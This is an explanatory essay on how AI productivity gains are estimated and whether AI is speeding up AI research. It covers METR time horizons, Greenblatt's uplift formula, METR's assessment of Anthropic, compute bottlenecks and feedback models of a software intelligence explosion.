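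Even within software, a tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models made the easier jump in 2024, so that year's progress looks larger than it was. This can't explain the growth since then, which has come on longer tasks.

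To convert a horizon into a productivity multiplier, METR would need to know how people spend their time when they do a task of a given length with a given model. That includes writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand. METR suggests collecting this data from screen recordings or the logs of coding tools. Until someone does so on a large scale, the answers to a single survey are the only link between the two trends.

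### The case for using it anyway

Productivity may have responded weakly to AI progress so far because models still couldn't do most of the valuable work. The writer Benjamin Todd argues that real jobs mostly consist of long, poorly defined projects that require people to work out what needs doing and coordinate with others. A model that can do well-defined, hour-long tasks makes little difference to such a job, while one that can carry out projects lasting several weeks might take over most of it. On this view, the multiplier could stay low through many doublings and then rise quickly, much as Amdahl's law predicts when AI takes over the last few tasks.

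Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests how this could happen in software. A one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is nearly impossible to divide between people because each action depends on the one before, but a year-long project usually consists of many smaller pieces. So once AI agents can reliably do tasks of about 80 hours, some might manage larger projects by splitting them up, while others do the pieces. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts this would work completely, since people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. But agents have far more patience than people for writing documentation, and she thinks the method could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

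If she is right, the earlier calculation's figure of 14 years of work is far too pessimistic. A horizon of a few weeks would be enough, but only for projects that agents can split up and check.

There is also good evidence that the underlying abilities have accelerated. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to earlier data on four measures of AI capability, then tested how well each curve predicted later data. On three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means steady doubling. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

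The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have done less to train models for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend would be harder to detect.

Epoch AI's result is a good reason not to extrapolate from 2023 alone, but it doesn't establish a precise new trend. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

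It is less clear whether the acceleration extends to ordinary work. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's measurements implied. Four months is a short time, but if the difference persists, even the slope of METR's trend will be a poor guide to progress in the workplace.

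### Exponential curves and S-curves

No productivity gain can grow exponentially for ever. Many technologies have followed an S-curve, on which growth is almost exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. One common version is

multiplier = ceiling / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where t is the date, r is the early growth rate, and m is the date at which the multiplier reaches half its ceiling. Long before m, the formula gives nearly the same numbers as an exponential curve. The ceiling has almost no effect on the early data, so early data contain almost no information about the ceiling.

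Exactly one such S-curve passes through METR's three survey answers of 1.3x, 2x and 2.5x, and its ceiling is 2.9x. If respondents had forecast 3x for 2027 instead of 2.5x, the ceiling would be 16x. If they had forecast 3.1x, no S-curve would fit, because growth would be slightly faster than exponential. Raising one guess by 0.6 therefore changes the projection from a limit well below 10x to no identifiable limit.

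The result depends just as much on which quantity we assume levels off. A multiplier of 1x means AI is no help, so we could fit the curve only to the gain above 1x. For a forecast of 3x, this lowers the ceiling from 16x to 3.75x.

The time horizon has many more data points but the same weakness. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to them because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The lack of a slowdown is evidence that the ceiling isn't close, but it doesn't let us estimate how far away the ceiling is.

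Growth could also become faster than exponential. A system that could do anything a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. In its January note, METR considers this argument good but hard to use. In one prominent forecasting model, a fully automated programmer arrives anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on which plausible value is chosen for how quickly the doublings speed up.

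More survey data would improve the extrapolation only gradually. The limit on productivity gains depends on how much of people's work AI can take over. Direct evidence about that, such as which tasks agents still fail at and how much time people spend checking their output, may reveal a limit before it shows up in the trend.

### Fifty times as much cloth

Gains of more than 10x have happened before. In *Learning by Doing* (2015), the economist James Bessen describes how the power loom and its later improvements changed cotton weaving in the United States. Over the nineteenth century, the cloth a weaver could make in an hour increased about fiftyfold.

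Spread evenly over a hundred years, that gain is about 4% a year, a rate that takes 59 years to reach 10x. It took so long partly because mechanics kept improving power looms for decades after the first ones, and weavers had to learn to tend several at once.

The effect on the wider economy was far smaller. American output per person rose roughly three- or fourfold over the same century, and most of that rise had nothing to do with looms. People still had to grow the cotton and sew the clothes, and weaving was a small part of the economy. The number of factory weavers grew, because cloth became so much cheaper that people bought far more of it. Further gains in productivity did not reduce the number of jobs until the twentieth century, when most people had as much cloth as they wanted.

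Weaving is a good precedent for a 50x gain on one kind of work, with a much smaller gain for everyone else. It is a poor guide to how quickly gains from AI will arrive, because companies can improve AI with a software update instead of installing a new machine in every mill. AI also helps with many kinds of work at once. But weaving was unusually well suited to automation, since cloth is easy to measure and every yard is much the same.

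### The slowdown of 2025

Sceptics can extrapolate badly too. One trial found a 19% slowdown among experienced developers using AI in early 2025. Anyone who still cites that result as a fact about AI in general is assuming that nothing has changed since, which is no better supported than projecting rapid gains from two surveys.

Models have certainly changed since the trial, when they could do tasks of at most about an hour and a half. Cotra reports that by February 2026 Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. People have also learned more about when to use AI. Anthropic's staff told the company in 2025 that they avoided giving Claude work that depended on unwritten knowledge of their code. AI's lack of such knowledge was one of the likely causes of the slowdown.

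Forecasters who work on this full time have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 made that forecast look much too low, and in March she guessed over 100 hours. METR measured 27 hours in November, close to her first forecast. But METR had moved to harder tasks by then, and the same models might well have scored higher on the old ones.

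Only METR's two trials have measured some of the same developers twice. The multiplier was 0.84x for all 16 in early 2025 and 1.22x for the ten who returned about eight months later. At that rate of growth, the multiplier would reach 10x in a little under four years. But the two confidence intervals overlap, so the results are also consistent with no improvement. The second trial probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

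## From faster researchers to faster AI research

AI companies can use the time their staff save to build better AI. How much sooner better models arrive depends on the research pace, meaning how fast a laboratory or field as a whole advances. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024, and that the median answer in a March poll of 130 research staff was a fourfold gain in output with Claude Mythos Preview. Yet the company judged that AI had not come close to doubling its research pace.

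That judgement comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. The company concluded that it had not crossed this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had improved on its predecessors by more than the trend predicted, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI's help with research. In a passage that Kwa quotes, the company called the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI and said it was mostly in engineering.

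All three can be true because they measure different things. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Research on algorithms depends mainly on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Better models come from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. A gain in coding therefore shrinks at each step where the other inputs have sped up less.

The poll and the code figure are easy to reconcile. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and she now writes eight times as much code and does her reading, planning and writing up twice as fast. METR's square-root formula then gives √(8 × 2), or four times the output, which matches the poll.

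### How much weight the poll can bear

Anthropic asked its staff about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have kept most Cadillac tasks out of the answers. But the company says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

An earlier Anthropic survey, about Opus 4.6, had worse problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The March poll had about eight times as many respondents, but a larger sample doesn't help if everyone overestimates.

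Greenblatt thinks 4x is very unlikely if it means researcher uplift. He calls this serial labour acceleration, and defines it as the equivalent speed-up of everything a researcher does. In his post for Redwood Research, he guesses about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, and stresses that his confidence is low. He also believes that Anthropic employees who have thought about it in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If he came to believe the 4x figure, his median forecast for AI that fully automates coding would fall from about four years away to 1.3 years.

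### From 4x to 1.75x

Greenblatt's post also explains how researcher uplift affects the research pace. If everyone worked X times as fast and had X times as much computing power for experiments, research on algorithms would go X times as fast. When the two change by different amounts, he uses

pace of algorithmic progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

Doubling researchers' speed alone makes AI research 1.46x faster, and doubling computing power alone makes it 1.37x faster. Researchers who think twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run. If researchers work 4x faster with no extra computing power, research speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.14x.

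Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. If a year used to bring three units of progress, two came from algorithms and one from larger runs. With faster researchers, algorithms bring 4.3 units and larger runs still bring one, so the year now brings 5.3 units, about 1.75 times as many as before.

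The table applies his formula to the other estimates.

| Researcher uplift | Where it comes from | Algorithmic progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess | 1.27x | 1.18x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's best guess | 1.66x | 1.44x |
| 4x | Anthropic's poll | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x | Needed to double all progress | 2.5x | 2x |
| 40x | Ten times the poll's median | 7.6x | 5.4x |

A pace of 1.75x is below the threshold, but few people would call it "well short of" a doubling. Either Anthropic didn't take the 4x literally, or it thinks researchers' speed matters less than Greenblatt thinks it does.

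Some evidence supports the second explanation. The system card also estimated that AI would need to provide roughly ten times the uplift the company observed before overall progress doubled. Starting from an uplift of 4x, that would be 40x. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this estimate because his formula puts the required uplift at only 5.3x, and he understands that the model from the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, puts it at around 8x.

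The 40x requirement would be right only if the exponent on researcher uplift were about 0.25 instead of 0.55. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and at 0.3, doubling progress would take an uplift of 21x. So Anthropic's claim is outside his range, but by less than the gap between 5.3x and 40x suggests. He also says the company may mean only that its survey answers would reach 40x by the time progress doubled, which he would find reasonable. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't tell which it meant.

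### Working back from the code

Kwa's July 2026 estimate of researcher uplift is 2.83x, the square root of the eightfold rise in code, so it doesn't depend on how productive Anthropic's staff feel.

That calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but a different elasticity would hardly change the result. The elasticity matters a great deal for large gains in Cunningham's formula because Cunningham starts from how much faster a task has become, whereas Kwa starts from how much more people produce, which also depends on how much time they choose to spend on the task. The last column of the table shows what we would infer if we knew only that coding had become eight times as fast.

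| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for 8x the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher uplift from 8x the code | Researcher uplift from 8x the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 2.0x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 4.5x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | 5.7x |

With a low elasticity, researchers soon have all the code they need and move to other work. They can still produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees most of their coding time for other work. With a high elasticity, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up produces the same amount. The two effects cancel almost exactly when output has risen 7.4-fold, so it is partly luck that Anthropic's figure of 8 gives such a stable answer.

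The share of time that coding took before AI matters far more. Kwa uses half because it is roughly the median of what colleagues and others find reasonable, but says the figure is substantially uncertain. With eight times the code, a share of 30% implies an uplift of 1.9x, and a share of 70% implies 4.3x.

Kwa also uses the code figure to rule out very low elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on coding, which seems implausible. At zero, they could never produce more than twice as much code, however fast AI made coding. The elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to public software projects would require coding to be about 270 times as fast. But their estimate is for substitution between code and the human effort that turns it into a release, so it may not apply to a researcher's working day.

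### Wordy code and useless code

Kwa's correction for padding, a factor of about 1.8, is based on only ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial, and its 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 2.57. Under the square-root formula, a correction of 1.22 gives an uplift of 2.6x, and a correction of 2.57 gives 1.8x.

Padding also weakens the argument against low elasticities. If the true rise in code was 4.4-fold, an elasticity of 0.25 would require coding to be only about 30 times as fast, with researchers spending 7% of their time on it. That share is still small, but no longer absurd for people who delegate nearly all their coding to agents.

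Kwa doubts that padding explains most of the increase. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and 8 times in the next two quarters, although the newer models didn't seem much wordier. This is a good argument if the newer models really aren't much wordier, but the evidence for that is anecdotal. Researchers who no longer have time to read their code may also not notice that it is getting longer.

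Even concise code can add little to research. Suppose that of every eight lines, three are as valuable as before and five are worth a tenth as much. Useful output has then risen 3.5-fold, and the uplift is 1.9x. The low-elasticity formula already accounts for some of this, because it makes each extra line worth less than the last. It needs further correction only if people write more of this code than is worth their time, perhaps because they enjoy it.

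AI probably also speeds up important code less than unimportant code. In one of Kwa's examples, half of coding time went to low-stakes code before AI. AI speeds up that code 23x but high-stakes code only 2.8x, and the overall uplift is about 2.5x. Other plausible divisions of the time give uplifts between 2.3x and 2.7x.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. If AI made everything except coding just 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x.

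Newer data from the company make it less likely that the increase comes from a change in who writes code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. It also found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention has therefore become the bottleneck, which is one reason to expect research to speed up much less than coding.

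Kwa expects Anthropic's research pace to double at an uplift of about 3.5x, compared with Greenblatt's 5.3x, even though both use the same exponents. A 3.5x uplift is enough to double algorithmic progress alone. Greenblatt's figure is higher because doubling overall progress also requires making up for the third that comes from larger training runs.

### An outside look at Anthropic

Greenblatt suggested in his post that an outside party interview AI companies' staff about uplift. METR did this at Anthropic and also examined the company's own records of how fast its models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment, which METR published on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal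 data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers the whole company's progress, so it already accounts for any time lost to slow experiments or code review.

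The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this estimate was about 1.7x before it included Anthropic's latest internal models. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

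The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4x. METR suggests that this last result may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look too steep, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

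### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A company can improve its models faster because it has more computers, hires better people or has a run of good ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but is substantially uncertain. Causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

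If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That need not contradict Anthropic's judgement in April, because the period METR studied began six months before the system card came out, and AI may have contributed much less in those months than it did by October.

Greenblatt did object to one of the system card's arguments. Anthropic had argued that any AI speedup in the development of Mythos Preview would be due to the earlier models that helped build it, not to Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research considerably, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

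By August, Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making the company's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

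METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

### What outsiders can't check

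Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR, the company said it withheld most of the key evidence to protect information that could help other developers. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have allowed a direct test of Greenblatt's formula, and details of bottlenecks.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. They have reasons to, because METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and has criticised the company's reports before. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. But METR needs companies' permission to do such studies, and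 it notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Even if Anthropic's models improve twice as fast on such tasks, they may be improving more slowly on tasks that need judgement.

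The assessment is still the best evidence so far that AI has sped up a whole research process rather than only the people in it. It also counts against the lower estimates of uplift. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that.

### From the research pace back to the researcher

We can also use Greenblatt's formula in reverse, to estimate researcher uplift from the pace of research. If AI alone has raised overall progress to 1.8x, algorithms must be improving 2.2 times as fast, which requires a researcher uplift of about 4.2x. That uplift is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in March, though by October they were using better models.

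Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a higher estimate. She assumes that AI has made algorithms improve two to three times as fast, and that researchers and computing power matter equally. The uplift needed is then the square of that speedup, or 4x to 9x. But faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Greenblatt's formula leaves this out. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may now be about 10x, although much more or less is plausible.

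Cotra means a tenfold serial acceleration of research, which she doubts the company could have achieved by hiring any number of people. She notes that staff informally report an uplift of about 12x from internal models.

If Cotra is right, at least one company already has 10x workers. But nobody has measured this uplift. Cotra infers it from the pace of research by assuming how much researchers' speed affects that pace, and she hadn't seen the redacted evidence when she wrote. Under Greenblatt's exponents, and if AI causes 80% of the acceleration, METR's lower figure of 1.3x would imply an uplift of only 1.7x, and its upper figure of 3x would imply about 9x. Staff's informal estimate of 12x agrees with Cotra's calculation, but it has the same weaknesses as other self-reports, and she doesn't say how they arrived at it.

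Even if the company's researchers had really become ten times as productive, its research pace would only have doubled. Research also depends on computing power, so a field doesn't move ten times as fast just because its researchers are ten times as productive.

### What a tenfold research pace would take

Under Greenblatt's formula, making algorithms improve ten times as fast with the same computing power would take an uplift of 10^(1/0.55), or about 66x. Making all AI progress ten times as fast, with no change in the growth of training runs, would take about 130x.

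He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x in either input. At an uplift of 30x, algorithms improve 6.5 times as fast, so a tenfold pace is outside that range. The uplift needed for a tenfold pace also changes greatly with the exponent.

| Exponent on researcher uplift | Overall progress with 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress | Uplift needed for 10x algorithmic progress |
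|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x | about 2,150x |
| 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x | 66x |
| 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x | 27x |

More computing power would make the target easier to reach. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year and considers a case in which it grows eightfold in two years. By the formula, an uplift of about 12x would then be enough for ten times the research effort. But computing power was also growing before AI helped much with research, and part of that growth was needed to maintain the pace of progress as ideas became harder to find. Ten times the effort would therefore produce less than ten times the progress.

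The formula may also overstate the effect of speeding up researchers, because it assumes an elasticity of 1 between their work and computing power. Greenblatt thinks this is roughly right for moderate changes but might be quite wrong once either input grows by orders of magnitude. If the elasticity is below 1, speeding up researchers alone can accelerate algorithmic progress only up to a ceiling. With his weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and fixed computing power, that ceiling is about 24x at an elasticity of 0.8 and 2.2x at 0.5. Below about 0.74, the ceiling is less than 10x.

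An elasticity of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, which implies that AI already makes algorithms improve about 2.2 times as fast. At that elasticity, 2.2 is so close to the limit of what faster researchers can achieve without more computing power that they would need an almost unlimited uplift to reach it. An elasticity of 0.5 is still possible at the lower end of METR's range, and Anthropic would then be much closer to the limit than if the elasticity were higher.

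## Whether the gains compound

If a laboratory doubles its research pace once, it then makes as much progress each year as it used to make in two. The gain compounds only if the better models it builds speed up its research again, to 4x the original pace and then 8x. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is consistent with either a one-time doubling or the start of compounding gains.

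Within a few years, compounding gains would far exceed steady ones. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's index of test scores before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Over three years, they would gain 45 points at the old rate and 87 at the new one. If the yearly gain kept doubling, from 29 to 58 to 116, they would gain 203.

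In Greenblatt's formula, each further doubling of overall progress also requires models that speed up researchers about four times as much as before. Progress doubles at a researcher uplift of 5.3x, quadruples at about 22x, and reaches eight times the old pace at about 85x, which is far outside the range where he trusts the formula. Cotra thinks this could happen quickly. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive work) within a year.

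### A simple model of feedback

Suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling the research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p is below 1 if the researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Meanwhile the easier ideas run out, so each doubling of A also divides the pace by 2^q. Together,

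growth rate of A = c × A^(p − q)

where c is a constant that sets the starting pace. If p equals q, the two effects cancel and A doubles at regular intervals. The table shows what happens if they differ slightly and the first doubling takes a year.

| Increase in A | Months if p − q = +0.2 | Months if p − q = 0 | Months if p − q = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 to 4 | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
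| 4 to 8 | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| 8 to 16 | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| 16 to 32 | 6.9 | 12 | 20.9 |
| Total from 1 to 100 | 56 | 80 | 122 |

At +0.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so under the formula A reaches infinity after 7.7 years. That can't happen, so growth would eventually have to level off in an S-curve, but it could accelerate for a long time first. At −0.2, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so growth continues indefinitely, but its rate keeps falling.

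The sign of p − q decides whether progress accelerates, but the starting pace matters too. If handing the research to AI immediately made progress ten times as fast, A would grow a hundredfold in about a year even at p − q = −0.2, where the gains don't compound.

### Estimates of the returns to research

It is hard to estimate p and q separately, but their ratio is easier. If AI software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the rising difficulty. In the model, that means p times the growth rate of effort equals q times the growth rate of A, so

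r = p ÷ q = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, p is larger than q and progress accelerates. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) of Forethought describes this as a common way to estimate r. Forethought is a research organisation that studies whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, its term for AI speeding up its own development in this way.

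Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the rate at which AI software improves with the growth in the number of human researchers. It finds that software is probably improving faster, which puts r above 1. If so, AI that fully automated its own development could produce far more advanced systems within months, even with no additional computing power.

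The estimate is very uncertain. In later work for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden had to rely partly on judgement to set a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Epoch AI has estimated an r of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of their tests. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but Stockfish shows that software can improve for years with r below 1.

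Davidson also considers one reason estimates of r may be too high. Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, one such algorithm makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. If a company discovers it and then builds bigger computers, part of the measured efficiency gain comes from the computers. During an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would hardly grow, so the company would not get that part of the gain.

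He shows the size of the error with the example of a company that triples its training run in a year. Its new algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, but only 2.5 times as efficient if the company compares them at the old scale. If research effort grew 2.7-fold that year, dividing the logarithm of the efficiency gain by the logarithm of the growth in effort gives an r of 1.2 with the first figure and 0.9 with the second. These values are on opposite sides of the threshold.

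Davidson thinks the actual error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training runs grow little in that time. He wants them to publish the measurements. Until they do, an estimate as close to 1 as Forethought's doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate.

### Computing power as a limit

In the simple model, AI supplies all the effort. With Greenblatt's exponents, however, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power multiplies effort by only 2^0.55. If r is estimated from years in which both researchers and computing power were growing, it would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. The required r falls if better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as reducing the computing power each one needs. If each doubling of A quadrupled the amount of research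 labour, an r of just over 0.9 would be enough.

This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic version gave about 2.6, at which researchers can easily make up for a shortage of computing power. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the biggest current models, the elasticity was about zero, so more researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips. Four companies are too few to show which version is right. That depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which the companies know much better than outsiders do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites the study among the reasons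 why bottlenecks could dampen an acceleration.

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides some newer evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that progress roughly doubled even though training compute didn't grow any faster. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. But it doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power caps the pace of progress at several times today's.

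Training compute also differs from the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*) argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. Allowing for that, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, while METR guessed 80%.

Greenblatt's formula gives a similar answer. Doubling overall progress takes a researcher uplift of 5.3x if computing power stays fixed, but only 2.5x if computing power also rises 2.5x. Without the extra computing power, that 2.5x uplift would have raised overall progress to only about 1.44x. So if Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's acceleration is weaker evidence of feedback through software, because much of the acceleration depends on buying or reassigning chips.

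Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave support to both sides on 4 December when he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, but that computing power is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

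If algorithms account for 80% of AI progress instead of Greenblatt's two thirds, the uplift needed to double overall progress falls from 5.3x to 4.4x, so faster researchers matter somewhat more than he assumed. But researchers found those algorithms by running experiments on a growing stock of chips, so we can't infer from Kaplan's statement how fast algorithms would improve if the stock stopped growing.

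The price of computing power suggests that it is already scarce. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found in spring 2026 that the price had risen by 30% in four months, after historically falling by about 30% a year. Higher prices give companies a reason to build more data centres, and revenue from better models helps pay for them. This is also a feedback loop, but it can only run as fast as people can make chips and connect them to electricity.

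Some forecasters think limits on computing power would slow feedback but not stop it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies may use to make their models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

### Training time

New software improves the AIs doing the research only after a company has used it to train a model. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists retraining, expensive experiments and diminishing returns as possible bottlenecks, but argues that none is decisive. The AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs.

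The starting pace determines how soon training time matters. In the +0.2 example, where the first doubling takes a year, the doubling time doesn't fall to three months until A has grown about a thousandfold. A three-month training run would hardly slow progress before then. If the first doubling took only four months, training time would become a problem after two or three doublings.

### Compounding without research judgement

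Models still choose research projects poorly. Anthropic tested them on 127 cases where the researcher's next step had been a good one, which was less favourable to the models than its study of researchers' wrong turns. They suggested a better step only about 20% of the time. Yet the company argues that its gains will compound even if Claude never learns good research judgement.

Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Anthropic supposes that people spend most of their time setting directions, which is less than a tenth of the work, while Claude does the rest. Each researcher can then steer far more work, and that work produces a better Claude.

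This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker one for unlimited compounding. Suppose that setting directions is 5% of the work, that people can't do it any faster, and that everything else becomes instant. By Amdahl's law, researcher uplift can't exceed 20x. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 20x uplift would make Anthropic's algorithms improve about 5.2 times as fast and its overall progress about 3.8 times as fast. After that, a better Claude would no longer speed up progress. The pace could rise further only if the human share kept shrinking, people learned to steer more projects at once, or the company got more computing power.

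Human review could impose a similar limit. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code. The company found that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the check helps, but it would still have let two thirds of them through.

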